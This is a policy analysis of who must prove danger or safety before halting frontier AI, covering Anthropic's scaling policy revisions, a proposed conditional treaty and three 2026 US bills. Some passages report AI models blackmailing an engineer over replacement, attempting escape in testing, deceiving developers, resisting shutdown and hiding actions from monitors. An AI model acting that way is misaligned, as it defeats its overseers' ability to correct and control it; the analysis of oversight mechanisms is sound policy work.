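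Anthropic would have faced a harder choice if the safeguards had not been ready. In version 2.2, it had promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until ASL-3 was in place, which leaves room for measures short of a halt. The company also judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. That same month, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the weapons threat depended mainly on large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. That may well be right, but an enforceable commitment would require someone other than the developer to agree.

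Release under ASL-3 also required Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-4, which it did. Its policy described the weapons capability that would require ASL-4, but not yet the safeguards. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out that capability, it would have had no defined safeguards to apply. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025.

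### What became of the pause commitment

The three leading companies' early frameworks all provided for pauses. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI would not deploy a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". If safeguards weren't ready, Google DeepMind would pause work or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the revision, it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and saying so publicly.

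Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't implement the required safeguards before reaching the next level. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

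Anthropic (2026) gave a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds as one reason for the change. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, since its own trigger required only that it "cannot rule out" the danger. But it couldn't use such uncertain evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, because they were still waiting for proof of danger.

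The other reasons were that governments had acted slowly and now favoured competitiveness, and that some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for a single company to put in place. The post cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company "felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

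Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations come close to a proof-of-safety rule. At each capability threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and Anthropic thinks third parties would ideally decide whether the argument is adequate. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. An appendix sets out what it still promises to do if certain things are true of its competitors.

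| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
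| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research, which METR and Anthropic were arguing over in the autumn of 2026. Even if a model clearly passed that threshold, a promise to delay would take effect only with clear evidence that the competitors were far behind or strong evidence that they were all safe. In a close race with secretive rivals, Anthropic may have neither kind of evidence, and the policy acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

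Version 3 of Anthropic's policy reverses the burden in Karnofsky's escape clause. Under that clause, a company must keep its promise unless it can point to a dangerous rival, whereas version 3 leaves Anthropic free to continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or behaving well. The policy also says the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

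Anthropic also kept redefining the research threshold as its models approached it. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, which was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. But it said this ability was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its new frontier models, rather than rely on those judgements alone. Under the current threshold, progress counts as doubled if models that would otherwise improve ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, improve about 81-fold instead. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI must push progress above its historical pace. If progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI, and AI tools kept it steady, the threshold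 would not be met, even though the tools had doubled the rate.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the company for admitting this openly rather than quietly breaking the commitments later. Other critics pointed out that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise and that people had relied on it. Some also thought the AI safety community had spent years on company frameworks when it should have pressed governments for liability laws or limits on data centres.

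Defenders replied that campaigns to slow AI directly had achieved even less, and that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had changed how companies behave. Anthropic credits frameworks like its own with informing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. That is a real achievement, though these requirements are much weaker than a duty to stop.

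Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November 2026 that no tripwire had required. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

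The company therefore decides both when this delay starts and when it ends. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down but calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Under that principle, development continues until Anthropic itself is convinced of the danger.

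### Have models already crossed the tripwires?

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online essay, argues that AI has already passed the point where developers should have stopped. It considers commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI behaved deceptively, pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done or nearly done all of these things. The essay concludes that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are warranted and the companies have fully implemented them.

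Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3, showed similar behaviour. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* (2025) reports that the model also attempted to escape during testing. But the ASL-3 safeguards on its outputs dealt with weapons. Version 2.2 had no threshold for deceptive behaviour as such. Until a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic did not have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals.

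The essay's examples wouldn't meet Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire either. A tripwire should describe a capability that brings a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, unless difficult safeguards are in place. It should also be specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval. A model could escape from a toy environment and still be too weak to do any harm outside it, and "some degree" of agency is too vague to test.

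Deception is the strongest of the examples, because it affects whether developers can trust their other tests. Karnofsky counts assurance against rogue AI among the difficult safeguards that suit an if-then commitment. Version 3 has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but a model meets it only if it also has extensive access to sensitive systems and enough skill to carry out serious sabotage. Deceptive behaviour in a test would not trigger a halt by itself, though it would make it harder for a developer to argue that such a model was safe.

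The example of agency has a closer precedent in Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing because it had concluded that the capability, at the level first considered, didn't require ASL-3. The company may have learned that its original trigger was in the wrong place. But a company that can move its own triggers as models approach them will find that conclusion easy to reach, so the essay's complaint has some force.

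Holding companies to the promises they would have made in 2020 would stop them from raising the threshold for a halt, but it would also prevent corrections that better evidence supports. Nobody actually made these promises in 2020. The essay reconstructs them knowing what models later did, and people who expected less danger might have reconstructed different ones.

To address doubts about whether models have really reached its milestones, the essay proposes that developers pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, not only when it definitely is. This is effectively a "cannot rule out" trigger, but it immediately leads to a halt instead of safeguards. Ending the halt would depend on agreement among safety researchers. The essay doesn't say how many would have to agree, so a few holdouts might be able to keep development stopped indefinitely.

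## Whom does the Conditional AI Safety Treaty ask to prove what?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit based in the Netherlands, wants governments to make an if-then commitment by treaty and let public AI safety institutes decide when to halt. Otto Barten, its director, proposed this Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time in November 2024, in a column titled *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. Scholefield and colleagues, who include Barten, published a fuller version in March 2025. The first version is a magazine column and the second is a list of recommendations at the end of a literature review, so it would be unfair to hold either to the standard of a draft treaty. But negotiators would have to start from this wording, which supports two different answers about who bears the burden of proof.

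### From a column to a list of provisions

In the column, the signatory countries, including at least the US and China, agree to halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI gets too close to loss of control. Barten leaves the institutes to decide where that point is, because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private labs. Barten thought all AI at the time was far below that level, so the treaty would not have affected it. It also would not affect future AI built for a single task, such as climate modelling. Labs could develop more general AI if they demonstrated to a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below "say, 0.002% per year".

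Scholefield and colleagues widen the treaty to cover misuse and other malfunctions, ideally in military as well as civilian models. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and could supplement it with other measures. Above the threshold, institutes or other public bodies would test each model periodically during development, with partial or full access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management procedures. Unlike Miotti, Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international research body.

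After the column appeared, one reader asked how countries would verify each other's compliance. The 2025 recommendations outline an answer. Governments would track AI chips through customs and financial records, look remotely for data centres and unusual energy use, and inspect sites. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation they use. The recommendations rate customs and financial data as the most feasible method and tracking devices built into chips as the least. They also suggest that an international body could carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. These methods could expose a secret training run, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether an openly declared model is safe.

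The abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", while the recommendations make governments responsible for enforcing a pause. An institute's finding would therefore have no effect until its government acted on it. The authors don't address what happens if the government refuses.

### Why not pause now?

Barten gives mostly practical reasons for a conditional treaty. Many people find an immediate global pause politically unacceptable, because the missing pieces of human-level AI may take a long time to arrive and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. But a breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. Barten therefore wants the treaty in place before such a breakthrough.

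Barten restated the proposal in a May 2025 episode of the London Futurists podcast, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*. Barten would have found it hard to impose a pause then, even with the power to do so, because AI had probably not reached the dangerous level and there was a big economic reason to continue. But Barten argued that signing early would still solve a coordination problem, because each country could plan to stop knowing that the others would stop too. Like Karnofsky, Barten also argued that sceptics could sign, because if they are right, the condition for a halt will never be met.

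That argument assumes the institutes will halt only dangerous models. A sceptic might worry that they'll halt safe ones too, and how serious that worry is depends on the burden of proof. If the institutes have to show that a model is dangerous, the sceptic risks little beyond the cost of audits and reporting, but a rule requiring proof of safety could keep a safe model halted.

Some readers had the opposite worry, that the plan amounts to racing toward the danger level and hoping to stop there. Barten's own point about breakthroughs strengthens this objection, because if a single training run can take AI from well below that level to well past it, institutes that test at intervals may find out too late.

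### "Convinced" or "determine"?

On the podcast, Barten described the treaty as a combination of an international agreement based on the precautionary principle (if something might cause extinction, don't do it) and the responsible scaling policies that AI companies had already adopted. This combination helps explain why it is hard to say who bears the burden of proof. The precautionary principle puts it on the developer, but a scaling policy lets development continue until test results require further measures.

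The *Time* column can be read as moving the burden of proof to the developer at the tripwire, much as some of the company frameworks do. Training continues until AI gets too close to loss of control. After that, countries halt even "potentially unsafe" training, and a lab that wants to continue has to demonstrate a low risk. The exemption could also serve as a relaxation condition, since a halted lab could presumably restart by demonstrating the same thing.

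The column leaves two gaps. Barten doesn't say what happens if the institutes can't tell how close a model is to loss of control, although "once we get too close" suggests that training would continue. It's also unclear when the exemption starts to apply. Barten lists current AI and narrow AI as unaffected, then says labs can develop "even more general AIs" if they demonstrate a low risk. Taken literally, that would require proof of safety for every future general model, including those far below the danger level. The rest of the column suggests that Barten meant only models near that level.

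The 2025 recommendations have a more serious problem, which is that two consecutive sentences place the burden of proof differently. Scholefield and colleagues first write that "AISIs should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", and then that governments should ensure a model's development is paused if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk".

Suppose an institute has tested a model for months and is still not convinced, but has not found an unacceptable risk either. If the "convinced" sentence sets the rule, development should stop because the developer has failed to meet a requirement. If the "determine" sentence sets the rule, development continues. The treaty proposal doesn't specify which default applies.

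The "determine" sentence is the stronger basis for assigning the burden of proof, because only it attaches a consequence to what the institutes find. Barten's online announcement of the recommendations, *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), also summarizes the treaty as a proposal to pause AI when institutes "determine" that its risks have become unacceptable. This is why people usually read the treaty as a proof-of-danger rule. But on that reading the "convinced" sentence has no effect, even though the announcement repeats it among the treaty's main provisions. In a reply below the announcement, Barten also suggested that a conditional treaty could ensure that "no unsafe projects can be built". A rule that lets a model continue whenever the evidence is inconclusive can't ensure that.

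Barten's wording on the podcast is ambiguous in the same way. Countries would pause training if AI is too close to a serious danger and "alignment has not been conclusively solved", which sounds like it requires proof of safety. Barten then explained this condition as a significant safety risk "as assessed by" a network of institutes, which sounds like it requires a finding of danger.

Safety cases are optional under the treaty, since the institutes "may also require" them, so they don't settle who bears the burden of proof. If an institute requires a safety case, the developer has the duty to produce evidence and perhaps also the duty to persuade; otherwise, the institute has to build the argument itself. The proposal doesn't specify whether a weak safety case is sufficient grounds for halting a model.

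An institute might also try to close the gap by counting its own uncertainty as risk. Suppose it puts the chance of losing control of a model at 1%, mainly because its tests are poor. That is 500 times the limit in the column, so the institute could determine that the risk is unacceptable without finding anything wrong with the model. The developer would reply that the 1% reflects the weakness of the tests and that the institute must show the true risk is above the limit. The treaty would need a standard of proof to settle this dispute, and neither version has one.

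The treaty therefore neither consistently requires proof of danger nor clearly puts the burden of proof on developers. One extra sentence could fix this by stating either that development above the threshold stops until the institutes are convinced, or that it continues unless they determine otherwise. Adding it would be politically difficult because the current wording could let a sceptical government sign by relying on "determine" and a worried one by relying on "convinced". They would discover their disagreement when the first inconclusive test results came in.

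Barten has accepted part of this criticism. When Barten shared the column, now titled *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, on an effective altruism forum, one reader objected that the title promised a solution while the text left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten changed the title and replied that the aim was to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause". Leaving the technical part of that question to the institutes is reasonable, since they are better placed than diplomats to judge how capable a model is. But deciding which side loses when the institutes can't tell means choosing between two kinds of mistake, and testing experts have no special authority to make that choice.

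On the podcast, a host came close to asking directly about the burden of proof. The host pointed out that a developer might say it had tested its model and found no danger, while critics say the tests were inadequate. Barten answered that developers are biased and preoccupied with making their models more capable, so governments should weigh safety against economic benefit. This answer leaves the decision to governments but doesn't address what a government should do if it has heard both sides and still isn't sure.

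### What does 0.002% a year mean?

The figure in the column works out at 2 in 100,000 a year. Barten calls it "the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors", but doesn't name a regulator or the kind of accident it refers to. Scholefield and colleagues don't repeat the figure. In a footnote on safety cases, they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. They use it only as an example of how another industry quantifies risk and don't propose it as a limit for AI.

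The column's limit is five times stricter than that goal, but it covers a much worse event, for which the same odds would be less cautious. Core damage means that a reactor's fuel has overheated badly, which need not harm anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted but little radiation escaped. Barten is worried about a loss of control that could end in human extinction. If loss of control always ended that way, a yearly chance of 0.002% would amount to an average of 160,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people.

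The limit also applies to each model separately. If twenty models each barely met it, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be 1 in 2,500 a year, or about 4% over a century. A treaty meant to protect the survival of humanity would need a limit on the total risk, and probably a way to divide it among developers.

For a single developer, though, the figure is very demanding. Barten told the podcast that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI, roughly one in ten over the next hundred years, was probably realistic. That averages about 0.1% a year, about fifty times the proposed limit for one model. Even if testing could support a figure of 0.002%, the word "demonstrate" leaves open how sure the regulator must be that the true risk is no higher. Barten's "say" before the number suggests he meant it as a placeholder, and negotiators should treat it as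 one.

### When two institutes disagree

Suppose an American company is training a model above the threshold. The US institute tests it and is convinced that the risk is acceptable. China's institute tests it too and determines that the risk is unacceptable.

They may not have run the same tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access and security clearance only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results. In early 2025, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did similar work between them. (Barten's column had listed China among the countries with an institute.)

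The model is covered, and because the company is in the US, the US government would have to enforce any pause. But the treaty proposal refers to "AISIs" in the plural throughout, without specifying how many of them have to agree. The outcome depends on that number, and reverses depending on which of the two sentences applies.

| Whose view counts | If institutes must be "convinced" of safety | If institutes must "determine" danger |
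|---|---|---|
| All institutes must agree | Development stops | Development continues |
| One institute is enough | Development continues | Development stops |
| Only the institute in the developer's country | Development continues | Development continues |

If a single institute's finding of danger is enough, China and the US can each halt the other's companies. If only the home institute's finding counts, each country regulates its own companies, which it could do without a treaty. The column's phrase "within their borders" fits this reading best, but that reading would give China little reassurance about American models.

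Recognising each other's results wouldn't necessarily end the dispute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a council of experts whose approval countries would need before relaxing their limits. It notes that a government and the council might still disagree because they weigh risks such as mass unemployment and rogue AI differently, or because one is more cautious overall. Two institutes could disagree for the same reasons while accepting every test result, especially as the 2025 recommendations set no acceptable level of risk. A shared number like the one in the column would at least narrow the disagreement.

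The treaty also has no procedure for breaking a tie, and no rule on whether training continues while the institutes disagree. On the podcast, Barten mentioned a single global organisation as an alternative to a network of institutes, and called the choice between them one of the "relative details". But when institutes disagree, that choice could decide the outcome. A global organisation could give one answer, although its members would still have to agree on how it votes.

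The US and China are still far from having to resolve such a case. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the US in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these commitments would require either country to halt a training run.

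## Who must prove what in the 2026 US bills on stopping a model?

No treaty on pausing AI exists, so the most precise wording on who must prove what is in draft US legislation. Three proposals from 2026 would let some part of the US government stop a model. Anthropic wrote one and circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the other two, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

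The government had already restricted models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order helps explain why two of the three texts restrict officials as well as developers.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Two days before the Commerce order, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the company's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework published with the essay, would have applied the power to models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

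The October draft is narrower. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

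The harm figures, which match those in California's AI laws, set how large the harm must be but not how probable, so much depends on how a judge interprets "imminent". A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous as soon as people can use it, but the first attack might be a year away. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that an attack was about to happen, Commerce would need evidence of a plot, which tests of the model can't provide.

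The process of halting a model starts with an independent evaluator, which registers with the Commerce Department and may be paid by the developer it checks. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must report it to Commerce within 72 hours. To halt the model, Commerce must petition a federal court, and the model stays in use until a judge grants an order.

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce must make its own detailed case in court, separate from anything the evaluator has said. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must also consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public.

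The burden of proof is therefore on Commerce, the party that knows least about the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator can't tell whether a model is dangerous, Commerce is unlikely to do better, and under this draft the model is not stopped when the evidence is inconclusive.

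Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the judge must weigh the harm from blocking a model but is not told to weigh the harm from leaving it in use. This one-sided instruction could well decide a close case, because the company's losses from a block would be certain and easy to express in dollars, while the harm from the model would be a disputed probability. It would matter less if the judge were sure that a catastrophe was coming, since a judge would hardly ignore that.

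Critics also objected that, under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so each judge would have to work that out afresh. Hashim adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft probably made a court order harder to get than under existing law.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply, answers that ordinary workplace hazards don't threaten permanent loss of control. Even for those hazards, the government can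 get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants a formal procedure that lets officials take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, and lets the developer quickly challenge the takedown. This would also improve on the June order, which Mowshowitz considers a damaging, improvised version of the same thing.

Cimino called the part of the draft that overrides state laws "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to rewrite it. Cimino also said it was probably time to revisit the harm thresholds, but offered only to continue discussing the burden of proof.

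### The FRONTIER Act

Critics presented the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as the stronger bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor it with four colleagues. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and includes two kinds of regular check.

The first applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years. They must publish their own framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have.

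The second check is whether those rules are good enough. It applies to developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period. They must hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator reports at least every six months on whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines the level as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model may therefore carry more risk than a less useful one, whereas Wasil and colleagues would hold both to the same limit.

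Licensing puts a burden of proof on evaluators. To get a licence, they must show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit methods that Commerce finds adequate. They lose it if a model they verified turns out to fall short, unless they show that they spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. An evaluator with doubts about a model therefore has a reason to put them in writing.

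But those doubts don't stop the model. A developer that receives a critical report has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. Commerce sees the results and can write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The bill itself doesn't authorise anyone to halt a model simply because its risks outweigh its benefits.

The FRONTIER Act requires "imminent catastrophic risk" to stop a model. As in Anthropic's draft, with the same harm thresholds, an evaluator that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the Secretary doesn't have to petition a court, and can suspend or restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

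The word "imminent" may also be easier to satisfy under this bill. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, a model that carries a material risk today of helping with an attack next year is already a "present" risk. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

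The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. The Secretary may also pick the hearing officer, in which case the department would be judging its own evidence.

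A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point, so the Secretary can't keep a model halted on old evidence alone. A developer can apply to have the order lifted early, and the Secretary must lift it if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof on such an application, but in practice the developer would have to give the Secretary a reason to lift the order.

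These emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not apply to restrictions on other grounds.

The bill also contains a slower way to stop a model. Because developers must comply with their own published frameworks, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce them. An if-then commitment, such as a company's promise to pause when a model reaches some capability, could then become legally binding. The government would have to prove that the company had broken its promise, which may be easier than proving that the model is dangerous. But a company that foresees this has a reason to promise less. It can also change its framework and publish a justification up to 30 days later, although it must still meet whatever minimum requirements Commerce sets. Anthropic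 dropped its pause commitment before anyone could enforce it this way.

### How court review changes the standard of proof

Courts can review the Secretary's orders under the FRONTIER Act only once they are final, but can hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional before then. The judge can set a final order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. A judge applying this test asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, whereas under Anthropic's draft the judge would have to be personally convinced.

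Suppose both laws allow a block when a model is more likely than not to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. After reading the same test results, Commerce puts the probability at 60% and the judge puts it at 40%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the block stands as long as 60% is a reasonable reading of the results. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge refuses the order.

The form of review matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because reasonable people can then read it differently. If a law had adopted Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, an official could reasonably have concluded from METR's estimate that the company was over it. A deferential judge would have let that finding stand, but a judge deciding afresh might not have.

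Deference makes it easier for officials to halt a model, but it has no effect on officials who would rather not act, because neither bill has a judge review a decision to leave a model alone.

That weakens a defence of court review that Amodei made in an early December post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduces in translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). Amodei argues that a blanket power to block models sounds strict but may prove lenient. Agencies with arbitrary power don't have to follow a disciplined process, so they may let models through with little scrutiny, while agencies that must justify themselves to a court tend to be more rigorous. This is plausible for an agency that has to defend its approvals, but under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would approve nothing and would go to court only to stop a model. Court scrutiny would make its blocks better founded, and probably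 rarer, but wouldn't make it more careful about the models it left alone.

A law can also require an agency to give reasons without having a judge decide everything again. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to state the factual basis for a final order in writing, publish it with any necessary redactions, and explain in writing any decision to lift an order or refuse a developer's request to lift it.

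In the same post, Amodei concedes that Anthropic should not have packaged the draft as something that looked like a complete bill, and that its provisions overriding state law were too broad. He had not read it, because the company was not yet making a serious attempt to pass a law. He is unsure whether Anthropic will write new bill text or give legislators a looser framework to draw on. 凤凰网 lists the measures he says Anthropic will support, which include mandatory testing, evaluators with access like that of employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. A waiting period would at least stop work for a while without anyone first proving danger, but it would not necessarily require the developer to prove safety before starting again.

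### The AI Kill Switch Act

The third text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to shut them down. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

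*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident has occurred", and incidents during structured testing don't count. A dangerous-capability evaluation therefore could never justify an order. Even if testers found that a model could walk a novice through building a bioweapon, the Secretary would have to wait until something went wrong in actual use.

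Once something has gone wrong, the bill sets a fairly low threshold for the Secretary to order action. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, well below the thresholds in the other two texts. The other kinds, which require no harm, include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system concealing its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read broadly, the last of these could cover fairly ordinary malfunctions. The bill partly offsets this by requiring any action the Secretary orders to be proportionate to the incident, so a minor incident might justify suspending a few accounts but not a full shutdown.

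Proving that an incident happened is easier than proving that a model is about to cause a catastrophe. Logs might show clearly that a system disabled its monitoring, but it is much harder to prove that the system "concealed" an "intention". The AI Kill Switch Act sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination. The Act also seems to exclude models that a company uses only internally, because it applies to companies that make the technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

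A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify how closely the court should examine the order, so judges would presumably apply something like the deferential test in the FRONTIER Act.

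Orders have no expiry date, and the bill sets no condition for lifting them. A company that fixed the fault three months later would have missed both deadlines and would need to persuade the Secretary to lift the order voluntarily. So although the government bears the burden of starting a shutdown, the developer in effect bears the burden of ending one. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a short clause setting conditions for lifting orders would fix it.

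### Does any of them put the burden on the developer?

None of the three bills requires a developer to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. The FRONTIER Act comes closest in form, since it bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's address, owners and contact details. The bill also requires developers to give evaluators access to their records, staff and systems. Developers must therefore produce much of the evidence, but the government still bears the burden of persuasion.

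Amodei's account of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, suggests why legislators might not ask more of developers. He says Anthropic concluded in 2024 that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them strongly disliked it. Amodei runs Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, but if he's right, a bill that made developers prove safety would have faced even stronger opposition.

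The bills of 2026 have not got far either. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. In Semafor's view that month, the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing in the Senate. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is also still a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass the two House bills before its current term ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Anthropic's draft never became a bill.

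| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Development and release continue | Development and release continue | The system stays in use |
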